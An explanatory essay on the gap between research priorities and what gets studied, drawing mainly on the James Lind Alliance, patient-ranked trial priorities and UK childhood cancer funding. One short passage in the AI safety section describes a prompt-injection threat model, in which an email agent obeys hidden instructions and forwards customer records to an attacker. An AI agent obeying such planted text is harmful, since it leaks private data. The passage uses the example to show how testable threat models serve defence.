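# The mismatch between the questions researchers study and the questions users of research need answered

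## Who uses research, and what a mismatch of questions means

A mismatch is a difference between the questions that users of research rank highest and the questions that research addresses, and it can be measured by comparing a list of each. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) reported such a mismatch in medicine. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments in priority lists that patients and clinicians drew up together, but 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials.

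Good research can still leave its users' questions unanswered. A careful trial of a new painkiller for arthritic knees, for example, may be of little help to a patient choosing between physiotherapy and surgery. The same worry applies to research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), whose users include companies about to release a system, organisations thinking of buying it and the officials who oversee both.

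### Asking, needing and studying

An end user of research is someone who must act on its findings, such as a patient, a clinician, a regulator or a developer deciding whether to release a model. A scientist who reads a paper to write the next one also uses research, but is not an end user in this sense. End users usually have little say in what gets studied. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* (Crocker, Moore and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers typically choose the questions and funders choose which of them to pay for, so the questions studied can differ markedly from those that people living with an illness, or treating it, would have chosen.

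What users ask for, what they need in order to decide well, and what researchers study are easily confused. The James Lind Alliance (JLA), a British initiative that helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on research priorities, has described the problem in two ways. The JLA's *More Than a Top 10* describes a gap between what researchers choose to study and what patients and professionals want to know. The JLA's guidebook (2021) describes a gap between current research and the evidence that patients and clinicians need every day.

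People often ask for the research they need, but not always. When the JLA ran an exercise on dementia, some people sent in questions that research had already answered. They needed someone to tell them the answer, and the organisers passed those questions to the communications team of the Alzheimer's Society. People can also need answers to questions they don't ask. For example, a patient is unlikely to ask about a side effect that nobody has mentioned. A priority list is based on what people asked for, so a mismatch measured against it is a gap between what people ask and what researchers study. Whether people's questions reflect their needs well enough to set the research agenda is a separate issue.

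### Where the James Lind Alliance came from

Iain Chalmers, John Scadding and Nick Partridge established the James Lind Alliance (JLA) in 2004. Chalmers had co-founded the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews the evidence on treatments. Scadding was dean of the Royal Society of Medicine, and Partridge had chaired INVOLVE, a body that promotes public involvement in research. The JLA is named after an eighteenth-century Scottish naval surgeon. According to Newcastle University's short history of the JLA, Lind gave each of six pairs of sailors a different remedy for scurvy for 14 days, and the pair who got oranges and lemons did far better than the rest.

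The alliance grew out of a forum on clinical trials that became the James Lind Initiative. In 2003 the UK's Medical Research Council and Department of Health appointed Chalmers and his colleague Patricia Atkinson to set it up. According to *The James Lind Initiative* (Chalmers, Atkinson and colleagues, 2019), the initiative's opening statement urged patients to press for trials of questions that matter to them but don't interest industry.

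Crowe and colleagues describe two pieces of evidence that prompted the new alliance. In 2000, Tallon and colleagues reported that patients and clinicians dealing with osteoarthritis of the knee had little enthusiasm for more drug trials, although drug trials made up the vast majority of published treatment studies. Three years later, Chalmers and others looked at British trials without commercial funders. The Medical Research Council and the charities mostly paid for trials that researchers had proposed, and these mainly tested drugs, mainly for cancer and heart disease. The health departments mostly chose the questions and invited bids, and their trials covered many more kinds of treatment and illness. Since no drug company paid for either group of trials, commercial funding cannot fully explain the focus on drugs, and who picks the question also seems to matter.

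The founders also complained about the answers research produces. Newcastle University notes that even when researchers study a question patients care about, they often fail to produce a result that anyone can use in practice. Comparing lists of questions will not reveal this failure, because a useless study of the right question still counts as a match.

### How a Priority Setting Partnership works

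The JLA works through Priority Setting Partnerships (PSPs). Each PSP covers one health area and produces a ranked list of questions, usually ten. A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians runs the partnership over 12 to 18 months, and an independent JLA adviser chairs the group. The first PSP, on asthma, finished in 2007. The National Institute for Health Research took over responsibility for the method in 2013, and by 2026 the JLA had facilitated over two hundred partnerships, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*.

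A priority setting partnership (PSP) begins with an open survey. The James Lind Alliance suggests that organisers invite people to write about what is important to them, because a request for "research questions" could put off those who know nothing about research. Clinicians are asked to recall a moment in a consultation when they did not know how to treat the patient. More than 2,500 people answered the survey on type 2 diabetes, but other groups are much harder to reach. *Exploring the challenge of health research priority setting in partnership* (Madden and Morley, 2016) describes a PSP on pressure ulcers, whose patients are often old, immobile and ill with several other conditions. They had no patient group when the work began, and some participants struggled with the word "uncertainty".

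Next, an information specialist discards submissions that fall outside the agreed scope and merges similar ones. This takes interpretation. In a PSP on mesothelioma, a cancer, two bereaved carers praised the doctors and nurses they could reach by telephone, and a patient wrote that it was good to know that someone would always call back. Such remarks became the question of whether weekly telephone support during chemotherapy reduces hospital admissions, side effects and anxiety. None of these three people had asked a question or mentioned hospital admissions. In its guidebook, the JLA describes this stage as subjective and asks steering groups to check the wording against the original submissions.

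The filter can also favour questions from professionals. *Learning from JLA Evaluations* (Crowe, 2015) reports that Rosamund Snow and Joanna Crocker re-examined the submissions to the PSP on type 1 diabetes. They found that, before anyone voted, organisers had been more likely to rule questions out of scope if they came from patients and carers than if they came from professionals.

The specialist then checks the merged questions against systematic reviews, which are summaries of all the reliable studies on a question. The early PSPs looked for treatment uncertainties, which are questions about a treatment's effects that no up-to-date, reliable systematic review has settled. Either no such review exists, or the review shows that doubt remains. The JLA counts a review as up to date if it is less than three years old. Since 2017 it has preferred the wider term "evidence uncertainty", because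 many partnerships now also ask about diagnosis, care or causes. In type 2 diabetes, 114 questions remained after this check.

A public vote shortens the list. Voters choose ten questions, and in some PSPs they also rank them. The organisers count the votes of patients and carers separately from those of clinicians, score each question by its position on each group's list, and add the scores, so a small group of patients counts as much as a large group of clinicians. The PSP on oral and dental health had 38 questions and gave 38 points for first place, down to 1 for last. A question that patients put first and professionals put twentieth would score 38 + 19 = 57, less than the 31 + 31 = 62 for a question that both groups put eighth. Adding scores can therefore place a question that both groups rank fairly high above one group's first choice, and the James Lind Alliance acknowledges that questions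 important to one group have dropped out as a result. The type 2 diabetes PSP did not combine the scores, because patients and clinicians disagreed sharply. It took the top ten from each side, added one more question that Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents had ranked highly, and went to the final stage with 24.

That stage is a workshop, normally a day long, where 12 to 30 people consider around 25 questions. Participants rank the whole shortlist at home beforehand. At the workshop they split into small groups, usually three in total, each with a mix of patients, carers and clinicians. They take turns to name the questions they consider most and least important. Each group then lays out a set of cards, one per question, and discusses what order to put them in. The chair combines the groups' rankings and moves people into new mixed groups, which revise the combined order. Finally,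 everyone agrees the top ten together, voting if discussion doesn't settle it.

Drug companies take no part in the JLA's process, and researchers cannot vote unless they also treat patients or have experience of the condition themselves. The JLA reasons that they already have other ways to influence the agenda. But this means the people best placed to judge whether a question is answerable have no vote on it. The JLA also concedes in its guidebook that different people on a different day could produce a different list, so there may be little reason to treat the tenth question as a priority and the eleventh as not.

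### Comparing two lists

An investigator can measure a mismatch by sorting a priority list and a record of research into the same categories and comparing each category's share. If drugs make up 20% of the treatments on the list and 40% of those in the recorded trials, the gap is 20 percentage points. A stricter method matches each study to individual questions on the list. When the record consists of funded projects, this is called grant mapping.

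Jun, Manns and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient*, applied the strict version to kidney failure. They started from ten priorities that Canadian patients on or near dialysis had agreed with carers and clinicians using the JLA's method. Two reviewers then matched studies from 2010 to 2013 to the ten. Only 17.4% of 1,116 published papers fitted any of them, and itching, the third priority, received almost no attention. The reviewers interpreted the priorities narrowly, so they counted a study of whether beta-blockers prevent heart trouble in dialysis patients towards the priority on heart health, but not a study of whether heart disease is linked to poorer thinking and memory in such patients.

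The wording of a priority can also make the match look much closer. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, mapped 452 funded studies to 23 priorities for childhood cancer and found that every study matched. The first priority, effective and kinder treatments, is broad enough to cover 365 of the 452, most of them laboratory studies far from clinical use. If the priority had been to find out which existing treatments do the least lasting harm, the same research would probably have matched much less well.

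Even with a perfect match, five of the 23 priorities received no money. The share of studies that address a listed priority can be low while the share of priorities with at least one study is high, or the reverse. *Mapping the gap* (Holliman and Saunders, 2025) compared 246 papers on emergency care from South Africa's Western Cape with 26 priorities that local experts had agreed. Only 24% of the papers addressed a priority, yet 21 of the 26 priorities had at least one paper. The papers were published between 2017 and 2021, and the list dates from 2021, so the researchers could not have been ignoring it. An earlier comparison in the same region used a national list from 2015 and found a match of 7%.

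The choice of people to ask matters at least as much. Wilson, Boundouki and colleagues (2024), in *Breast cancer research gaps*, had 510 people rank the same 22 research themes, after scores out of ten proved too similar to set priorities (the averages all fell between 8.9 and 9.7). Patients, clinicians and the general public all put better prevention first or second. Scientists put it sixth, and ranked predicting which treatment will work for which patient first. Scientists' rankings also agreed least with patients' rankings, with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.84 for the public and 0.75 for clinicians, although only 43 scientists took part.

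Users also disagree with each other. In *European Glaucoma Society research priorities for glaucoma care*, finding a cure was a top priority for patients but not for doctors, possibly because the doctors doubted it was feasible. Children with cancer most wanted a better time in hospital, with better food, toys, internet access and open visiting. This ranked sixth on the list they shared with adults, and it is one of the five priorities for which Bish and colleagues found no funding. A study that asked only the children would have found a greater mismatch.

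The match between research and priorities can be measured by number of studies or by money. Jun and colleagues found similar shares in three kinds of record: 17.4% of papers, 22.5% of registered trials and 21.4% of funded studies matched a priority. The share of funding that matched ranged from 20.6% in the United States to 33.3% in Australia, though the Australian figure is based on only nine studies. In childhood cancer, the order of the priorities can depend on which measure is used. Seven studies on giving families the information they need received £0.98 million, while four on preserving fertility received £1.66 million. Crowe and colleagues warn that some priorities call for research other than trials, which a trial register may miss. This could make work on non-drug treatments look scarcer than it is.

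The sorting depends on judgement. Two researchers who independently mapped a sample of the childhood cancer studies agreed on 88% of them. Crocker and colleagues, coding 515 priorities from 51 partnerships, found it hard to reach consistently high agreement without discussion and brought in an adjudicator. A gap of a few percentage points in any of these comparisons could easily come from how the items were coded. It is also unclear what share of studies should address the ten priority questions, since ten questions cannot cover everything worth knowing about an illness.

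### The users of AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers train models (programs that learn from huge amounts of data, such as those behind chatbots) to behave as their developers intend. Others examine the computations inside a model, test its abilities before release, or build tools to monitor it in use.

Research results matter to at least four kinds of user. A developer about to release a model needs to know whether someone with no training in biology could use it to make a dangerous virus despite the company's safeguards. A hospital considering a model to summarise patients' records needs to know how often it will leave out a drug allergy, and whether a tired doctor would notice. A regulator reading a developer's test results needs to know whether the tests would have revealed any serious fault. A person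 whose benefit claim a model has marked as suspicious wants to know whether the model was wrong, and who can correct the mistake.

The developer, the hospital and the regulator each face a deployment decision, a choice to release, restrict, buy or withdraw an AI system. The benefit claimant does not. The parallel with medicine is weaker here, because a patient can usually refuse a treatment, while a claimant may learn of the model only after it has been used in their case. Some deployment decisions now need documented evidence. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and that New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 1, 2027.

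The four questions are invented examples, which reflects a difference between the two fields. Medical investigators could start from lists that patients and clinicians had made. Most studies of AI safety research did not ask its users what they wanted to know, so someone else had to judge what would help them. A gap measured this way may be a disagreement among experts, and it is weaker evidence of a mismatch than a gap measured against a list that users ranked themselves.

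AI safety researchers often have a threat model, which is a specific account of how an AI system could cause harm, through which steps and by whose action. Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a model that can take actions by itself, read and answer its staff's email. An attacker sends a message with instructions hidden in the text. The agent obeys them and forwards customer records to the attacker, who sells them. "AI might leak private data" is too vague to be a threat model because it contains no steps that anyone could test or block. Once the steps are written down, the company can ask how often the agent obeys hidden instructions, and whether forbidding the agent to send files outside the company would prevent the theft without making the agent useless. A paper showing that the same model refuses more of the harmful requests its own users type may be excellent work, but it doesn't answer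 either of the company's questions.

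## Patients' and clinicians' priorities compared with registered trials

In the late 1990s Deborah Tallon, Jiri Chard and Paul Dieppe, at the University of Bristol, made the comparison that helped to prompt the JLA. They collected 930 studies of treatments for osteoarthritis of the knee, a disease that gradually damages the joint and makes it painful. Drugs accounted for 59% of the studies and surgery for 26%. Physiotherapy, education for patients and complementary treatments such as acupuncture made up the other 15%. The team also asked patients what they most wanted researchers to study. Of the 67 who answered, 24 (36%) ranked knee replacement first and 14 (21%) chose education and advice.

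Crowe and colleagues later summarised the result as researchers favouring drug trials while patients and clinicians favoured non-drug treatments. This is accurate but easy to misread, because patients' first choice was knee replacement, a major operation, and surgery was already the second most studied kind of treatment. The survey of 67 people was also too small to show that patients wanted more research on surgery than they were getting. The 36% has a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values consistent with the answers) of about 25% to 47%, which includes surgery's 26% share of the studies.

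*Public priorities for joint pain*, by Carter, Strauss and colleagues, compared the treatments that studies tested with the ones patients ranked first. It found clear gaps for drugs and education. Half of the studies tested oral drugs (59% if injected drugs are included), but only 4% of patients ranked oral drugs first. Education was tested in 3% of the studies, but 21% of patients ranked it first.

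A count of studies also doesn't measure their quality. Crowe and colleagues reported that patients and clinicians both wanted more rigorous evaluation of surgery and physiotherapy. People can reasonably want better surgical trials even when hundreds of surgical studies already exist, and a comparison of shares would not show this.

The 930 studies go back to 1950, whereas the patients answered at the end of the 1990s. Among studies published from 1995 onwards, the share on drugs had fallen to 49% and the share on surgery to 23%, while the share on exercise and physiotherapy had reached 14%. Researchers were already moving away from drugs, so part of the mismatch was between patients' current priorities and older research.

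The patients' answers are harder to interpret. *Exploring the priorities of patients with osteoarthritis of the knee* (Tallon, 2000) describes a questionnaire sent to 112 people with the disease. Nine in ten used oral drugs, and they rated surgery, oral drugs and injections as the most effective treatments. For research, though, they chose surgery, which few of them had had, and education, which they did not think worked very well. They may have wanted researchers to find better ways of teaching people to live with the disease. Some of those who chose surgery may have wanted a knee replacement rather than research on surgery.

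The Bristol team also compared the research with the treatments people used. Tallon, Chard and Dieppe (2000) reported in a letter to a medical journal, *Consumer involvement in research is essential*, that 93 of the 112 people surveyed replied, though some skipped questions. Among those who answered the relevant question, 63% had tried physiotherapy and 53% had received some education about their condition. Neither treatment accounted for more than 7% of the studies. This may be the more robust finding because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what research is for.

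In 2008, Carter and colleagues asked about priorities again, adding a question to a far larger postal survey of older adults with joint pain in North Staffordshire. From a list of 13 topics, 1,396 people picked a top priority. Keeping active came first with 38%, followed by joint replacement with 9%, education with 8%, tablets with 7% and injections with 6%. Drugs were again unpopular, but surgery was now only slightly ahead of them. Respondents had pain in any joint, and many were presumably far from needing an operation. They could also choose "keeping active", and the choice of topics can greatly affect the results of such a survey. Some topics, such as reduced swelling, were outcomes that a drug might achieve as well as any other treatment.

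The survey also included a space for other topics, but only five of the 382 people who used it wrote a question. Others described their operations or recommended cabbage-leaf poultices, and one offered to explain how to ship a container to America.

### Fourteen partnerships and 1,682 trials

Crowe and colleagues extended the comparison to the 14 PSPs that finished between April 2007 and March 2013. The PSPs covered asthma, urinary incontinence, vitiligo, prostate cancer, schizophrenia, type 1 diabetes, balance disorders, life after stroke, eczema, tinnitus, cleft lip and palate, Lyme disease, pressure ulcers and dystrophic epidermolysis bullosa, a rare disease that makes the skin blister.

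Together the PSPs had produced 149 priorities. Two of the researchers sorted the treatments named in these by type, using categories from an earlier survey of British trials. If a priority named two treatments, they counted both. If it named more than two, they counted it once as "mixed or complex", and if it named none, they put it under "other". This gave 126 mentions of treatments.

To represent registered trials in the comparison, the researchers took a random sample from a World Health Organization platform that combines trial registers from many countries. They included only trials that were registered between 2003 and 2012 and were recruiting patients in the UK. After checks, 1,682 remained. The researchers used keywords to separate commercial trials from non-commercial ones, and often had to follow web links to find out what a trial was testing. They found 1,069 treatments mentioned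 in the 879 non-commercial trials and 798 in the 803 commercial trials.

The table in the original article had a mistake in the non-commercial column, where the three counts added up to 1,036. After a reader spotted it, Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) published the corrected table below in an erratum. The drug figures did not change.

| Type of treatment | PSP priorities (126 mentions) | Non-commercial trials (1,069 mentions) | Commercial trials (798 mentions) |
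|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals (medicines made from living organisms) | 18% (23) | 37% (397) | 86% (689) |
| Surgery and the care around it, radiotherapy, medical devices and diagnostic tests | 23% (29) | 31% (332) | 11% (89) |
| Everything else: exercise and physical therapy, psychological and complementary therapies, diet, education, social care, the way services are run, "mixed or complex" treatments and "other" | 59% (74) | 32% (340) | 3% (20) |

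Crowe and colleagues draw attention to the 3% rather than the 86%, which is unsurprising because drug companies test drugs. If commercial trials hardly ever mention psychological or physical treatments, few of them can have compared a drug with one. A patient deciding between antidepressants and talking therapy needs that comparison, and a trial of an antidepressant against another antidepressant or a placebo does not provide it.

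The comparison with non-commercial trials is more interesting because their funders had no drug to sell. Drugs accounted for 37.1% of the mentions in these trials and 18.3% in the priorities, a gap of about 19 percentage points. If the mentions were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would be about 11.5 to 26 points.

The 126 mentions are not quite independent, because all the priorities of one PSP come from the same people discussing the same illness, and a single priority or trial can supply two mentions. They therefore provide less information than 126 independent mentions would. If this halved their effective number, the interval would widen to about 9 to 29 points. That still excludes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. There is more reason to doubt that the two percentages measure the same thing.

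### Priorities that name no treatment

Crowe and colleagues classified some priorities as "other", such as "Which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia?" The answer might be a drug, a diet or an exercise programme, and the people who asked expressed no preference. But the table puts the question in the same row as exercise and social care, so it adds to the apparent demand for non-drug treatments. This problem affects trials less, because each trial has to test a specific treatment.

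The table doesn't show how many of the row's 74 mentions from PSPs name no treatment, and that number can't be worked out from the totals. The 149 priorities produced only 126 mentions, so at least 23 priorities contributed none, presumably because they were not about the effects of treatment.

If 30 of the 74 mentions named no treatment and the researchers had left them out, drugs would have made up 24% of the remaining mentions (23 of 96). The researchers would have had to leave out 64 of the 74 for drugs to reach the 37% found in non-commercial trials. Excluding the mentions that named no treatment would therefore probably narrow the gap but not close it.

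The result is much less robust if the open questions are counted as possible drug questions. Counting just 24 of the 74 that way would bring drugs to 47 of 126, or 37%, and eliminate the gap. That would overstate the demand for drug trials, since an open question is not a request for one, but the original method understates it.

The gap between the priorities and the commercial trials is much more robust. Even if none of the 74 mentions named a treatment and all were excluded, drugs would make up 44% of the rest (23 of 52), about half their share of commercial trials.

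### Different illnesses on each side

The priorities came from 14 priority setting partnerships (PSPs), while the trials could concern any illness. This could affect the comparison because some illnesses are better suited to drug treatment than others.

Suppose there are only two illnesses, A and B. Drugs make up 80% of the treatments that patients ask about for A, and 80% of those in trials for A. For B, both figures are 20%. If A accounts for 10% of the priorities and 50% of the trials, drugs will make up 26% of the treatments in the priorities (0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20) and 50% of those in the trials (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20). The totals would differ by 24 points, more than the 19-point gap in the real data, even though there is no mismatch within either illness.

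The real samples could well differ in this way. Non-commercial funders in Britain have historically paid for many trials in cancer and heart disease. The 14 PSPs include one on cancer and none on heart disease, but they also include cleft palate, tinnitus and pressure ulcers, for which drugs are relatively little help. If half the non-commercial treatments were for cancer and heart disease, and drugs made up 55% of those and 19% of the rest, the overall figure would be 37%, as in the table. Yet outside cancer and heart disease, the trials would match the priorities almost perfectly. These proportions are invented but not far-fetched.

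This comparison can't show whether the choice of illness is part of the mismatch, and so whether researchers should pay more attention to tinnitus, because nobody asked patients to rank tinnitus against cancer. The 14 illnesses are on the list because somebody organised a PSP for each of them, and the organisers could have had many different reasons. Madden and Morley explain that the PSP on pressure ulcers began when a research programme on wounds approached the JLA. The programme chose pressure ulcers partly because involving patients would be hardest there.

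An investigator could solve the problem by comparing each PSP's priorities with trials for the same illness and then averaging the 14 gaps. The knee study compared priorities and research for the same illness and found a large gap for drugs. This kind of mismatch can therefore exist within one illness, but the evidence is a single case from the 1990s.

The shares of questions and trials about drugs can also differ even when every question has been answered, because some questions take more trials than others. Suppose a list has one question about drugs and four about other treatments, and researchers answer all five. If the drug question takes four trials, because there are four drugs to test, and each of the others takes one, drugs will make up 20% of the list and 50% of the trials.

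PSPs also remove questions that research has already answered. If drug research is further ahead, more drug questions should drop out, and the list will tilt towards other treatments even if patients care about both equally. These removals probably explain little of the gap. *How should multiple myeloma research change in a patient-oriented world?* (Bridges, Fowler and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers of a Canadian PSP on myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells, removed only seven of 66 questions at this stage. In the PSP on pressure ulcers, organisers removed one. It is harder to know how many questions people never submitted because their doctor could already answer them.

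Crowe and colleagues acknowledge that trials cannot be expected to follow priorities set at the same time. Some of the trials were registered four years before the first PSP finished, so the researchers running them had no list to follow. They also warn against assuming that the same pattern would hold for other illnesses or for questions further down the lists.

They also suggest that they may have underestimated the mismatch, because non-commercial trials were more prominent in the early years of the sample than in the later ones. This would affect a figure that pooled all the trials, but it is less clear why it would change the gap for commercial or non-commercial trials taken separately.

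The trial register may also miss other kinds of research. *(Mis)alliances in treatment research priorities*, a commentary published on the mental health research website The Mental Elf, treats this as a critical weakness and suggests that a database of publicly funded studies might have contained more work on non-drug treatments.

### Later priority lists

Crocker and colleagues looked for themes that recurred across different areas of health in a much larger set of priorities, 515 from 51 British PSPs that published between 2016 and 2020. They did not compare the priorities with trials, but their counts can still show whether drugs remained a small part of what people asked about.

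Twenty-five priorities concerned the benefits and risks of drugs, compared with 39 for surgery, 33 for physical treatments, 21 for psychological and behavioural treatments, 17 for medical devices, 14 for digital technologies and three for cell and gene therapies. Drugs make up about 16% of the total, close to the 18% in the earlier lists. This share is approximate because one priority can appear under several headings.

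The PSPs' topics partly explain this result. The 51 include partnerships on physiotherapy, occupational therapy, heart surgery, repeat knee replacement, children's leg surgery and digital technology for mental health. People who meet to discuss heart surgery are unlikely to put a drug at the top of their list. The low share of drugs may therefore reflect who organised a PSP as much as what patients in general want.

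The largest group of treatment questions did not fit any of these headings because they left the kind of treatment open. In 76 priorities, from 37 of the 51 PSPs, people wanted to know the best treatment, therapy or way to manage a condition. If these are added to the total, they make up a third of it.

If the 14 earlier lists had the same proportion, about 42 of their 126 mentions would name no treatment, and drugs would make up 27% of the rest. The gap with non-commercial trials would then fall from 19 percentage points to about 10, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 20. This estimate is crude because the proportion comes from later PSPs on other topics, but it suggests that the 19-point figure is too high and that the true gap could be quite small.

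The Canadian PSP on myeloma looks like a counterexample. In its first survey, 594 people submitted 3,042 questions. A second survey drew 651 people, and in April 2021 a workshop of 23 patients, carers and clinicians settled the final order. They ranked a cure first and new immunotherapies (treatments that use the immune system against the cancer) second. Their lower priorities included treatments with fewer side effects, ways to personalise treatment, the best drug combinations for patients who relapse, and how to reduce or stop medication safely. Nine of the ten priorities were mainly about treating the disease or its effects, and the other was about faster and less invasive diagnosis.

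Bridges and colleagues had expected something closer to the earlier finding. People had asked about mental health, diet, exercise and the burden on carers in the first survey, but these questions later fell in the ranking. They think this makes sense because myeloma has no cure, and new drugs for it arrive quickly and have serious side effects. They also mention a local exercise in Oxford in which seven of the top ten questions concerned drugs, treatments and their side effects. Patients' priorities therefore seem to depend on how much drugs can do for their illness, which for myeloma is a great deal, rather than on a general dislike of drug research.

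The myeloma list also shows how much the comparison depends on coding. On a plain reading, only three of its ten questions name a drug treatment: those on immunotherapies, reducing medication and drug combinations. "How can we cure myeloma?" names no treatment, and neither do the questions about new treatments, personalised treatment, bone damage, side effects and aggressive disease. Under Crowe and colleagues' rule, all six would go under "other" and add to the non-drug row. A list that its organisers describe as largely about drugs would be coded as 30% drugs, and the comparison would show a demand for non-drug treatments that hardly anyone had expressed.

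A company would not be keen to answer some of the drug questions on the list. For example, patients want to know whether they can safely take less of a medicine or stop it for a while. Counting drug trials would group a trial of that question with a trial of a new drug to add to the others, so a mismatch for this illness would be easier to find by looking at which drug questions researchers study.

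A PSP's final list also depends on its rules about which questions to accept. In the type 1 diabetes PSP, one of the original 14, the questions from patients that organisers ruled out included ones about a cure, causes and prevention, and policy (Snow and Crocker 2015, slides). The final list had a question about stem cell therapy as a possible cure, but as an "overarching research aspiration" placed above the ten numbered priorities. In myeloma, the question about a cure was number one. Someone comparing the two lists might conclude that people with diabetes care less about a cure, when the organisers had handled the question differently. Snow and Crocker recommend that patients and carers help to decide the scope and the rules for rejecting questions.

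### How well a list represents patients

The value of a comparison with trials depends on the quality of the priority list it starts from. Madden and Morley give an unusually frank account of how the list was made for pressure ulcers, which are wounds that form when someone stays in the same position for too long.

Hardly any of the frail, elderly people most at risk of pressure ulcers took part. The patients who answered the first survey were younger than most people with pressure ulcers and more likely to live at home. Among the patients who voted on the questions, 93% lived at home, 59% were between 40 and 64, and four in five used a wheelchair. Half of the voters were health professionals. The organisers also asked for opinions at public events on some questions that only one group had ranked highly, and 50 professionals, six patients and four carers voted there.

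The organisers tried to reach people in care homes. They got permission to visit two homes and a rehabilitation centre, but the centre could not find anyone at risk who was able to take part. Most residents of the homes were happy to chat, but did not want to deal with the consent forms that the ethics rules required. Those who talked found it hard to discuss a wound they might never get, since they had enough illnesses already. The steering group agreed that this work was important but that they lacked the time and money to do it properly.

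It is hard to say which way this biases the list. A wheelchair user of 50 and a bedridden woman of 85 may both want to know how to prevent an ulcer, but one might ask about cushions and the other about how often staff will turn her at night. Neither question is about drugs, so comparing drug shares would not reveal that half the patients were missing.

Turning people's words into research questions was also difficult. One woman wrote about her husband, who was paralysed by multiple sclerosis and had had two pressure ulcers for more than eight years. A nurse had tried many dressings. The wounds hurt so much that he preferred to stay in bed, and they got worse whenever he went into a hospice to give his wife a break. Madden replied with six possible research questions, on topics including dressings, posture, equipment and pain relief, and asked which mattered most. The woman said on the telephone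 that the questions interested her, but she most wanted to know how to make the ulcer heal.

A classification by treatment cannot handle a wish like hers. It could go under "other", because it names no treatment. If the organisers use one of the six questions instead, it becomes a request for research on dressings or mattresses. The category therefore depends partly on who does the sorting. To deal with this, the online survey offered a form that guided people towards the format of a trial question, with a type of patient, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, but only a third of respondents used it.

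The organisers extracted 960 questions from 359 submissions, and 28% of the questions were not about the effects of treatment. These were mainly about what causes pressure ulcers and how they develop. The JLA wanted questions that trials could answer, so the organisers put these on a separate list of 220, which they published, asking anyone who used it to get in touch. By 2016 nobody had. Other people wrote that the solutions were already known but staff weren't applying them. A trial of a new treatment would not help these people, even if it matched the top priority.

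Merging similar questions made the list short enough to vote on, but removed most of the detail. The top priority, "How effective is repositioning in the prevention of pressure ulcers?", combined questions about whether to turn patients every two hours or every four, what angle to tilt them at, and how to move from a wheelchair without damaging the skin. People also asked how being turned at night affects the sleep of the patient and of whoever shares the bed. A researcher could fairly claim to have addressed the priority with a hospital trial that compared two turning schedules and measured only the number of ulcers, but the results would not tell a couple at home how turning would affect their sleep.

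The final meeting agreed on 12 priorities, but some patients and carers felt that certain professionals had not listened to them. The emphasis also changed during the day. Prevention had stood out in the surveys, and participants at the meeting gave treatment a high place as well, because some ulcers are unavoidable and so little is known about how to treat them. Madden and Morley do not claim to know whether the emphasis changed because people learned from one another, which was the purpose of the meeting, or because the most confident speakers got their way.

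Afterwards, representatives of the body that manages publicly funded trials met the steering group to discuss commissioning some research. They hoped the group would narrow the 12 broad priorities to precise trial questions. The group refused because its members did not think they had the authority to guess what the people who sent in the original questions had meant. They thought researchers applying for funding should narrow the priorities themselves, involve patients in doing so, and justify their interpretations.

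## What gets funded after priorities are published

To find out whether publishing a list of priorities changes what gets studied, someone has to look at what funders paid for after the list came out, and preferably also before. Grants are better evidence for this than published papers, because a paper that appears this year may report a study designed five years ago. Comparing priorities with research at a single moment is not enough. If most trials test drugs and most patients ask about something else, researchers may know what patients want and prefer other work, or nobody may have told them. The trials that Crowe and colleagues counted could not distinguish between these explanations, since some of them began years before the first list appeared.

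### £113 million for childhood cancer

The most detailed record of this kind is for childhood cancer in the UK, where Bish and colleagues matched 452 projects to the 23 priorities of a priority setting partnership (PSP). The work grew out of a meeting between the PSP's organisers and 16 organisations that fund cancer research. In a group exercise, what the funders said they were funding largely agreed with what they thought they should fund. The organisers wondered whether the funders assumed that others were funding the remaining priorities, or thought other things were more important. Everyone agreed that it would help to know what was being funded.

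The researchers identified 66 likely funders. Three had publicly searchable databases, and the researchers wrote to the other 63. Of those, 19 had funded no relevant work, eight declined to take part and nine never replied, which left 30 funders, including the three with databases. Between January 2020 and July 2025, these 30 awarded £113 million. The median grant was about £125,000 and the largest was £4.17 million. The total excludes core funding for research centres, so it may miss some of the work done there.

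The table shows the three priorities that received the most money and all five that children and young people chose in their own workshop.

| Priority, with its rank on the shared list | In the children's top five? | Projects | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective and kinder treatments (1) | No | 365 | £94.2 million |
| Why children get cancer, and whether it is preventable (2) | Yes | 73 | £16.6 million |
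| Why children relapse (5) | No | 44 | £9.6 million |
| Faster diagnosis and start of treatment (4) | Yes | 15 | £2.6 million |
| Emotional support for children and families (11) | Yes | 3 | £0.4 million |
| Treatment closer to home (9) | Yes | 3 | £0.2 million |
| A better experience in hospital (6) | Yes, first | 0 | £0 |

Three quarters of the 452 projects were pre-clinical, meaning laboratory work done before any test in patients. Only 36 were clinical trials. The children's first choice received no funding, and neither did four other priorities: the move from child to adult services, the emotional wellbeing of staff, the long-term effects of extra medicines such as antibiotics and laxatives, and life with a Hickman line (a tube that stays in a vein for months for giving drugs and taking blood).

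These figures describe the portfolio around the time of the list, so they can't show how funders reacted to it. The PSP launched its survey in 2020, the year the funding period began, and the journal article presenting the priorities appeared in 2023. Some of the grants therefore went to researchers who had no list to consult. Bish and colleagues report a single total for the five and a half years, so it is unclear whether the later grants fit the priorities better than the earlier ones.

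### How a broad question absorbs a portfolio

Every project matched at least one priority, largely because the first is so broad. The published counts allow a rough test of how much its wording matters. If the first priority had covered only treatments already being studied in patients, the 310 pre-clinical projects under it would no longer match it, though some would still match another priority, such as the one on relapse. The other 22 priorities have 221 matches between them. The 87 projects with no link to the first priority account for at least 87 of these, so at most 134 projects under the first priority can also have matched another. At least 176 of the 310 would therefore match nothing. With the same research, the share of the portfolio that fits the list would fall from 100% to between 31% and 61%.

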